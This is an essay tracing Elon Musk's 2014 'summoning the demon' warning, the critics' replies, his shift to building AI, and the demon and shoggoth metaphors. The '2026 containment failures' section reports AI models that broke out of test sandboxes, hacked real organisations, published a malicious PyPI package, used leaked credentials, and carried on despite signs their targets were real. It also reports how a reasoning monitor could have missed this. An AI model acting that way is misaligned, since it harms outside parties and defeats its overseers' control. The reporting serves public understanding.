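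## Musk's "summoning the demon" remark of October 2014

In October 2014 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) marked the centenary of its aeronautics and astronautics department with a three-day symposium. Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and Tesla, spoke there on 24 October with Jaime Peraire, who ran the department. They talked mostly about space. *AeroAstro turns 100*, the university's account in MIT News, includes Musk's plans to land a rocket booster on a floating platform and his description of a Mars colony as "insurance" against human extinction on Earth, but leaves out his answer about AI.

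That answer came a little over an hour into the video. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has the fullest transcript. An audience member asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it and whether it was close to ready. Musk did not say whether he had plans. He said that people should be very careful with AI and that, if he had to guess, it was probably "our biggest existential threat". He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international, "just to make sure that we don't do something very foolish".

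Then he said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and added, "Doesn't work out." According to Salon's *We're summoning the demon*, people laughed. The questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000 going to Mars, and Musk replied that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a puppy dog compared with what he had in mind. He was still thinking about this when the next person asked about telecommunications, and he had to ask for the question again, according to Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage*.

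Other transcripts differ slightly. Some end with "Didn't work out", perhaps because, as Emerj points out, the *Washington Post* and other publishers reported the remark before MIT's video was online. One difference affects the meaning. Electrek's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying "Increasingly scientists think" there should be oversight, which would mean he was reporting other people's opinion. But Live Science's *Elon Musk*, the Daily Dot and Salon all quote him as saying "I'm increasingly inclined", so the call for regulation was his own.

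Most headlines left out Musk's call for regulatory oversight. Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) gave it one sentence. Strange's *We are 'summoning the demon' with AI* called it reasonable and even prudent, but the rest of the article was about demons.

### Musk's reading and investments

Musk had been voicing this worry for months. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence and how hard they might be to control. Musk recommended it on Twitter on 2 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reproduces another post, in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence".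 A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do.

Musk had also invested in AI companies. He, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had put $40 million into Vicarious, which planned to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. He had invested in DeepMind too, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page that reproduces Wikipedia's text. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he was not looking for a return and liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on" (Hern and Gibbs, 2014). Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose advisory board he had recently joined, mentioned the same motive when it published his MIT answer.

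Musk may have meant this sincerely, and investing in a field to watch it is not the same as running it. But his money helped pay for the work he was warning about, which makes the "we" in "we're summoning the demon" somewhat apt.

### The argument in the remark

In Musk's story, the demon offers the man no bargain, so the remark makes no claim about AI developers' motives. The man relies on holy water, as in Marlowe, and a pentagram, as in Goethe, and they fail. Reporters described the remark less carefully. Strange, for example, wrote that Musk had described a struggle "for the soul of mankind itself", although Musk had not mentioned souls.

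Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI developers are trying to create something far more powerful than themselves.
2. They are sure that they can control it.
3. People who are sure of this turn out to be wrong.
4. If the developers are wrong, the harm could reach everyone.
5. So AI is a threat to humanity's survival, and governments should oversee its development.

Musk's argument depends mainly on the claim that people who are confident they can control the demon turn out to be wrong, and he supported that claim only with stories. He could not cite a real case of escape because no developer had yet built such a machine. Stories are a biased sample, since people rarely tell ones in which the demon does its work and leaves. They also don't consistently support him, because in the Faust book and in Marlowe the circle holds and the conjurer chooses to leave it. The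 image also implies that the machine would have a motive of its own. A demon has purposes before anyone summons it, whereas a computer program has only what its makers put into it, deliberately or by accident.

Two weeks earlier Musk had made a better argument. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) quotes him on a machine that goes through "recursive self-improvement", in which it makes itself more capable and uses the new ability to improve itself again. He said the effect would be very bad if the machine's utility function, the measure of success it works to maximise, was harmful to people. This is much the same danger as Wiener's war machine. A sceptic can also dispute specific parts of the argument, such as whether a machine could improve itself in this way or whether its designers could correct the measure in time. At MIT Musk left the mechanism out, and Fox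 News' *Elon Musk says we are summoning the demon with artificial intelligence* noted that he "was not specific about any particular threat".

Musk's call for regulatory oversight is also milder than his story suggests. If conjurers always lose control of the demon, oversight will not help them, and the sensible policy is not to summon one. Oversight makes sense only if some precautions work or if the overseers are willing to forbid the attempt, and Musk did not say which he meant.

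### Critics and defenders

Several leading AI researchers thought such warnings were at best premature. Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told everyone to relax in his Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He did not name Musk, but he complained about prominent people "who are in tech but not AI". Motherboard presented the essay as an answer to Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

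Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people. The Roomba, which he thought was perhaps the most autonomous robot in the world, could not tell a person from any other obstacle. He did not expect malevolent AI for at least a few hundred years and called worrying about it "pure fear mongering". His timeline is the weakest part of the essay, because he also concludes that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, citing a review of 95 predictions in which experts did no better than anyone else.

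Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, replied in December. University of Washington CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports his argument that people like Musk confuse intelligence with autonomy. He considered an AI that starts pursuing its own purposes as implausible as a calculator that starts making its own calculations, and pointed out that software at the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test. The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) quotes him at greater length, including his claim that "full artificial intelligence" within twenty-five years is far less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity.

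Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply early in 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on them yet. Asked about the next forty years, he said only that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

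All three were answering a claim about machines with evil intentions or a will of their own. Demons have both, so Musk's image made that a natural response, but it doesn't address his earlier point about a machine with a badly chosen goal. When Etzioni returned to the subject in 2016, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell similarly objected, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had surveyed researchers' opinions without addressing the explanation that gave Bostrom's book its influence.

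Some critics worried more about the remark's effect than about whether it was true. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, who had won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Musk was no Luddite and that few people invested as much in AI research. But he said that "inflammatory comments about 'summoning the demon'" set the field back because they could frighten the public and politicians into withdrawing support. ITIF (2016) named no project that had lost money this way. Julie Wittes Schlack defended Musk in WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016), and found it odd to call the man behind reusable rockets an enemy of innovation.

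Others welcomed the attention but disputed the details. An AI researcher writing in The Conversation a week after the talk doubted that AI was the biggest threat, because a large asteroid is more certain to destroy humanity and climate change is more likely to do serious harm soon. He expected AI to threaten jobs first and widen the gap between rich and poor, and invited readers to join the debate. Edward Moore Geist of Stanford said that the idea of machines with "demonic powers" required extraordinary evidence. But Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him agreeing with Bostrom and Musk that it was time to take the policy questions seriously.

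The law professor Ryan Calo later objected that Musk's warnings distracted from harm that was already happening. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes him saying it was odd to hear about killer AI from Musk after a person had died in one of Musk's cars while it was driving itself.

### Containment failures in 2026

In 2014, Musk's only evidence that developers would overestimate their control came from stories. By 2026, several companies had accidentally let AI models into other people's computers while testing the models' hacking ability.

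OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations over the course of six runs. It reported these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth incident, from January.

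Meta followed on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during another test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

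Anthropic has published the most detail. In each of its cases, Claude had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. Claude was told that this was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left Irregular's test machines online, and neither company noticed for months. One Claude model could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name.

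In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, so that the fictional company would install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for the number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

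These cases support Musk's claim about false confidence, because people had relied on a barrier that was not there. They are weaker evidence that a powerful AI will defeat a real barrier. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) draws this distinction between OpenAI's models, which found their own way out, and those of Anthropic and Meta, which went through an opening people had left by mistake. OpenAI's case is therefore much closer to the story of the man with the pentagram.

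Fixing the configuration error would not have solved the whole problem. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic also changed its mind about its own cases. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In September it said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, with edits to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away evidence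 and pursued their task recklessly, which are both forms of misalignment.

The same investigation's findings do not fit Musk's image of a demon. The models never tried to hide the evidence of what they had done, did not coordinate with other models, and showed no goal beyond the exercise. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it has asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate as well. Under later questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which makes it harder to describe the models as reckless but honest.

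On this evidence, Etzioni was right that an intelligent machine need not have a will of its own. But he and Brooks expected such a machine to remain a harmless tool, and these models worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch, without anyone directing each step, and broke into the computers of people who had not consented. They resemble the broom in Goethe's poem more than a demon, but the apprentice could see the water rising, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

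It was not a full loss of control either, since PyPI's security systems removed the package and Anthropic could stop its tests. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which hardly fits Musk's "Doesn't work out". But that rate is a poor measure of how well containment works, because it is unclear how many of the other runs had an open connection or a reason to use it. As with Weinberg's reactors, even a rare failure becomes likely when companies run enough tests.

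Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this way. In a simulation of the PyPI incident that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also tested several monitors on the original records. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed it because it judged from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

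Two days after Meta's disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to the company that such misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". In the letter, she asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose failures (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). These requests are a more specific version of the oversight Musk had asked for just before he mentioned the demon.

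## Musk's move from warning to building, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015, less than three months after his remark about the demon, Musk pledged $10 million for research on making AI safe to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015) announced a global programme to keep AI "beneficial to humanity". In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk says he donated because leading AI researchers had called safety important and he agreed with them. According to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

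All of this fits the 2014 warning. Yet by 2026 Musk owned an AI company that was struggling to catch up with its rivals, and he said he expected humans to lose control of the technology. The several reasons he had given for building AI are hard to reconcile.

### A counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court records. That December they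 and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit.

Altman was making the replacement argument, now a common defence of AI companies, which holds that refusing to build changes little, or makes things worse, because someone else will build. Musk already distrusted Google. A reader's comment on *OpenAI email archives*, an online collection of the founders' correspondence, quotes him telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, by then part of Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to The Decoder.

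Carelessness at Google and a victory for DeepMind are different dangers. The first might let a machine escape everyone's control, which is what Musk had warned about in 2014. The second might leave a machine under the control of one company or one man. A second laboratory offers some protection against a monopoly but none against escape, and it may make escape more likely because two groups can now make the mistake and each has a reason to hurry.

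Musk promised OpenAI far more than he gave it. According to OpenAI (2024), he told his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless", and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI says he donated less than $45 million, while other donors gave more than $90 million. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts his donations at about $38 million, paid between December 2015 and May 2017.

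By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they discussed turning OpenAI into a business. Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In an email that September, which OpenAI (2024) published in a later reply to his lawsuit, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly and proposed a board that might grow to sixteen members, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

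Two of Musk's co-founders at OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, did not believe he would give up control. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied that he had had enough.

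Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, which he called the only path with any hope of competing with Google. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure". Brockman replied, in part, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left in February, saying he would build AGI at Tesla.

Two people who heard Musk's farewell talk testified about it in court eight years later, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Josh Achiam, a researcher, said Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he worried about what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety, because catching up mattered most, and that "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose."

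Both witnesses had reason to make Musk look bad, since Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. But in his published emails from those weeks, Musk also dwelt on Google's lead and barely mentioned safety. The reported remark about sheep has some logic, because a cautious laboratory that nobody needs to copy may have little effect on the outcome. But the same reasoning would excuse any company that is behind from being careful until it catches up.

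### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). He started his own AI company, xAI, in the same month, according to OpenAI's timeline.

Signing the letter and founding the company were not strictly contradictory, since a person can want everyone to stop and still decide to compete if others refuse. But a pause by the leading laboratories, which did not happen, would have suited a newcomer with no model of its own, so the signature is weak evidence of what Musk was willing to give up.

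xAI grew quickly. It raised $6 billion in 2024, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought it for $250 billion in stock, according to The Information. Musk later said that xAI had not been "built right first time around" and had to start again from the foundations.

### What the trial showed about his motives

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused them of stealing a charity by turning it into a business to enrich themselves. He testified that he had given his money, time and reputation because OpenAI was to be a non-profit that shared its technology openly. His lawyer argued that OpenAI had also broken its founding commitment to put safety first. When his lawyer asked him for the worst case, Musk said it was "that AI kills everyone". The judge told him not to make such statements again.

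OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control. Altman testified that Musk had at one point asked for 90 percent of the shares and had always wanted a majority. The co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, and Altman remembered him saying that perhaps it should pass to his children. Musk answered that new investors would have reduced his share, as they had at Tesla, where he held about 15 percent. His 2017 email supports his account of his plan, though it contained no guarantee.

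Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said Musk was suing to help xAI. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked the jury why he had not set up xAI as an open non-profit if he really believed that AGI belonged in one. This was a good question, and it did not depend on anyone's memory of 2017. Musk had already agreed under cross-examination that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI had the same problem.

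On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not decide whether Musk had founded OpenAI for safety or had wanted it for himself, and he may well have done both.

### From "10% to 20%" to "enjoy the ride"

Musk had become more cheerful about AI in public by October 2024, when he told a conference in Riyadh that it was "most likely going to be great", with a chance of perhaps 10 to 20 percent "that it goes bad". He still called it a significant existential threat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*, noted alongside these remarks that xAI was reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

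In July 2025 Musk presented Grok 4, the latest version of xAI's chatbot, a day after Grok had made headlines for posting attacks on Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler". He guessed that AI would be good for humanity, but said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

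Musk went further in a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of humans. Even so, he thought the most likely result was an "age of amazing abundance". He could see no way to stop AI, and at times he thought that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", so his philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride."

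Minton Beddoes asked twice about the 10 to 20 percent. Musk first said the risk was "not zero", and later that the universe would end in a thin grey soup anyway, so what mattered was the journey. She asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he said, which may have been his answer or only a concession to her point. *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International, 2026) reports that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test.

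Musk also spoke frankly about his own part in the race. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, some of its staff had left to found Anthropic, and Anthropic now led the field. These steps had sped up AI, which he said he had not intended. Since every option seemed to lead to faster AI, he could be sad about it or "join the club".

In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, and Musk addressed the staff by video. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports him saying that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he was not used to losing. He reportedly also said that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore needed to build it before other companies did. The meeting was private, so his exact words are less certain than those in the interview.

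### Can his reasons survive his own warning?

Over these years, Musk has given four reasons for building AI: he would build it more safely than his rivals, nobody can stop AI, the expected benefit is large, and he wants to see what happens.

Musk's claim to be safer is hard to reconcile with his 2014 warning, which made no exception for a conjurer with better intentions than his competitors. At Cursor he apparently gave up the claim to control. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it matters who builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it. Gizmodo's *Not used to losing* assumes that Musk trusts only himself to build it, but Landymore points out that Musk did not make even that argument coherently.

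One possible answer is that whoever builds the first such machine might give it decent aims while it still accepts correction, and those aims might last after people lose control of it. The builder's character and skill would then be extremely important. But Musk would have to show that xAI is better at this than other companies, and the evidence for that is poor. He admitted in court that xAI carries the same risk as other for-profit companies, and its chatbot had praised Hitler.

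Musk's business with those rivals weakens the claim further, because he would be unlikely to supply them if he believed that the world depended on his finishing first. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, while Musk mocks Anthropic's fears about AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). It also rents to Google, the company OpenAI was supposed to counterbalance. Musk reportedly renamed the SpaceX AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026).

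The argument that nobody can stop AI is easier to reconcile with Musk's position in 2014, when he asked for oversight and did not propose a ban. He may simply have lost hope. But even if trying to stop AI is a waste of effort, a person can still decline to help build it. One commenter on *OpenAI email archives* makes this point by citing the New Testament verse that temptations are bound to come, "but woe to anyone through whom they come". Musk's history also counts against him, because his attempt to counter the momentum he calls unstoppable added to it.

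Musk's most important remark on this point was his tentative statement that he would not press a button to stop AI even if one existed. If so, his inability to stop AI is not why he keeps building it, and his case for building it depends on the benefits.

A large expected benefit is compatible with a grave danger, and in 2014 Musk had put no number on the danger. But he argues from the most likely outcome and leaves out how bad the other one is. Let *p* be the chance of disaster, *G* the gain if AI goes well and *L* the loss if it does not. Building is better than never building only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. At Musk's 10 percent, the loss must be less than nine times the gain, and at 20 percent, less than four times. If "goes bad" means that everyone dies, as Minton Beddoes took it to mean, few people would accept either limit without a long argument, and Musk has not offered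 one.

Few of his critics want to forbid AI forever, so it is fairer to compare building it now with building it more slowly. Suppose human extinction has a value of zero and a delay would cut its risk from 20 to 10 percent. The chance of a good outcome then rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the delay is worthwhile unless it destroys more than about 11 percent of that outcome's value. Someone as hopeful as Musk about the age of abundance should want to press a button that slows AI down, provided the extra time reduces the risk.

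His optimism also assumes, without defending the idea, that machines outside human control will choose to provide for people. In 2014 he saw losing control of the demon as the disaster, but in 2026 he expects people to lose control and still live in abundance. His comparison with chimpanzees suggests otherwise, since humans have taken much of the chimpanzees' forest and left them endangered.

Musk's wish to witness the result doesn't contradict his 2014 warning, because someone can want to see advanced AI and still think it dangerous. He gave a similar reason for his early investments, which he said he had made to keep an eye on the field. The wish is harmless as a private consolation, but as a reason to build AI it resembles Faust's appetite for experience. Musk could watch without building anything, and satisfying his curiosity would do nothing for the people who share the danger but not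 the curiosity.

### Did he change his mind for good reasons?

Musk's defenders can say that he tried nearly everything else first. He warned the public, asked for regulation, paid for safety research, helped to found a non-profit and signed the call for a pause, but other companies went ahead regardless. Staying out would have spared him responsibility for the result but left him with less influence. He has also kept asking for oversight. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes his proposal that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, should have a week or two to inspect each other's models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. He said he would work with Altman on this if necessary. In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, Musk responded, "Dario is right."

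That proposal is more specific than anything he said at MIT, and it is more credible coming from a participant than from a bystander. His admission that he had accelerated AI also counts in his favour, since someone merely inventing excuses would have left it out. He could also reasonably have revised his guess over twelve years.

The case against Musk begins with the order of events. He sought control of OpenAI in 2017, announced a rival project in 2018 and started xAI in 2023, and he gave his estimate of 10 to 20 percent more than a year after that. He justified building AI first as a counterweight to Google, then as inevitable, then as a route to abundance, but from 2017 onwards each justification supported building it under his own control. *The Economist* says his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". His support for Amodei required little of him.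 President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down almost at once, and by 17 September, according to Grech, Musk had not defended it.

Musk has so many interests that his motives are hard to separate, and it would be wrong to treat his fear as an act. He could reasonably have moved from warning to building if he had learned that AI was easier to control than he thought, or that his taking part made it safer. But he says he now expects control to fail and believes his earlier efforts sped up the race. He has become more willing to accept the danger, though he has found little reason to think it is smaller.

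Musk is therefore now more like Marlowe's Faustus than the man with the holy water in the story he told at MIT. That man believed he was in control, whereas Faustus goes ahead with his bargain even after Mephistopheles tells him that the spell never compelled anyone.

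## How the two images spread after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

In earlier uses of these images, the person who struck the bargain or summoned the demon was usually a scientist or an engineer, though Weinberg cast society as Faust. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, writers could also apply the images to its many users, accusing them of selling something they should have kept or describing them as amateur conjurers. Some Christians went further and said that a demon might really be answering.

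### Who has made the bargain?

In the most familiar version of the pact image, critics accuse developers of trading safety for power. Musk nearly described himself this way when he reportedly told Cursor's staff that AI would escape human control and that SpaceX had to build it first. Critics got another example in July 2025 from a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic might now take money from autocratic sources. He wrote that the Middle East had easily $100 billion to invest, and that without this money "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

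Battelle Media's *Tech And Society's Faustian Bargain* (2025) quotes Amodei's memo as an example of hubris. That is probably the wrong word, because someone who feels he must justify taking the money can see what is wrong with it. The memo therefore fits the pact image better than the summoning image. But Amodei was prepared to give up a scruple about investors, and the memo does not show that he gave up any safety precaution in return for the money.

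The same article is mainly about users, who give up their privacy in the bargain. It describes how technology companies have for twenty years offered people a service in exchange for their data, then used the data to make leaving difficult. The data once consisted of names, searches and purchases. By July 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT and sending it more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, many about things people would not have typed into a search engine.

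*The AI Bargain* (Graeff, 2026) describes users as trading away their skills. Graeff borrows the term "moral deskilling" from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. People who follow satellite navigation get worse at reading maps, and he fears that people who accept a machine's verdict on a loan or a medical treatment will get worse at asking for reasons and arguing about them. He admits that the evidence of harm to attention and learning is contested.

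Graeff's account shows why the Faustian comparison fits users badly, though he never mentions Faust. He expects companies to build AI into email, word processors and school software until opting out is unrealistic for most people. Unlike Faustus, who hears the terms before he signs, these users agree to nothing in particular, and they may notice what they have given up only when they try to do without AI.

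Governments are the remaining party to the bargain. According to a hostile paraphrase by Battelle Media, Sam Altman told Washington in July 2025 that enemies with AI would spend enormous sums to defeat American democracy and that only companies like OpenAI could prevent it, so the government should leave those companies alone. The Trump administration did so that same week. Battelle Media's article quotes a report by the news site Axios that AI makers were getting "everything they have ever asked for or could possibly want". On this view, a government gains growth and protection but gives up some of its ability to refuse the companies. It can still withdraw by passing a law, at least until it depends on them too heavily to risk doing so.

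The article concludes that, of the two Fausts' endings, AI companies are counting on Goethe's, in which Faust repents and goes to heaven, so they take what they want now and expect forgiveness later. But Goethe's Faust does not repent. Angels rescue him anyway, after other people have died for his building project. The actual ending would have made the article's point more forcefully.

### A face nobody asked for

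Technologists also talk about demons, monsters and ghosts, but usually as a joke or shorthand. Most of these jokes are about how developers make AI models.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so a patient reader can in principle work out what it will do. Developers of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, start with a mathematical function that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They feed it text and have it predict each next word. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. Eventually the model can write an essay or a computer program, but nobody has written down the rules it follows. Its developers can look at every weight and still can't tell what it will do with an unfamiliar request, so they have to test it.

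A few months before ChatGPT appeared, an artist demonstrated this with an image generator, which learns from pictures in a similar way. In April 2022, Steph Maj Swanson, who lives in Sweden and posts as Supercomposite, was experimenting with negative prompts, which ask for a picture as unlike the given words as possible. The opposite of "Marlon Brando" was a logo of a city skyline with gibberish lettering. Swanson asked for the opposite of the logo to see whether it would be Brando, and instead got four pictures of the same haggard older woman with red triangles on her cheeks. One looked like an album cover, and the woman is called Loab after its title.

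Swanson then mixed Loab with harmless pictures. The results were often bloody, and Loab's face kept reappearing, even though the program had trouble reproducing the faces of celebrities. In September Swanson published an account online as "a true horror story", and it spread quickly.

Waite (2022), in *Loab*, reports the explanation given by the artist, Swanson. The model arranges concepts as if on a map, with related ones close together. An ordinary prompt sends the model towards a place on the map, and a negative prompt sends it away, possibly to a region nobody would have thought to visit. Swanson guessed that Loab lay close to gory images through a statistical accident, and said that Loab "isn't really haunted, of course".

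Swanson had chosen which pictures to pursue and would not name the software, which made the search hard for others to repeat. The story is therefore poor evidence of how often such things happen, but it does illustrate that a model can contain a consistent character that its makers did not design and probably did not know about.

### The shoggoth

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror story that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. They are huge, shapeless creatures that grow eyes and limbs as they need them. An ancient race bred them as slaves, but they gradually developed minds of their own and rebelled.

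*Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, by Goujon and Ricci, traces the comparison of AI to a shoggoth through 1,271 posts on the social network X and other sources. The comparison began in 2015 as a remark about appearance, when Google's DeepDream software turned photographs into slug-like animals covered in eyes and a Reddit user asked whether it had created a shoggoth. On the last day of 2022, a user named TetraspaceWest posted a crude drawing with a different meaning. It shows two identical many-eyed monsters, one labelled GPT-3, after an OpenAI language model, and the other GPT-3 + RLHF. The second holds up a small smiley-face mask.

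In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. TetraspaceWest was replying to a user who complained that people could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to make it understandable. Goujon and Ricci read the smiley face in the drawing as the comfort that people added. A more elaborate version from February 2023 labels the monster's body as the first stage of training, a human face growing out of it as the stage that teaches the model to hold a conversation, and the smiley as RLHF. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used that version to explain training in a series of posts that received nearly 700,000 views.

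In 2023 an AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that the shoggoth was "the most important meme in A.I." (conversation reproduced in Genetic Literacy Project, *What is the Shoggoth?*, 2023). The meme was still around in December 2025, when stickers of it appeared at a conference party. Lambert shows them in *What's With the Shoggoths?* and thinks the meme is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models.

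A shoggoth is a better comparison than a demon in one respect, because its masters made it and it developed its own purposes only later.

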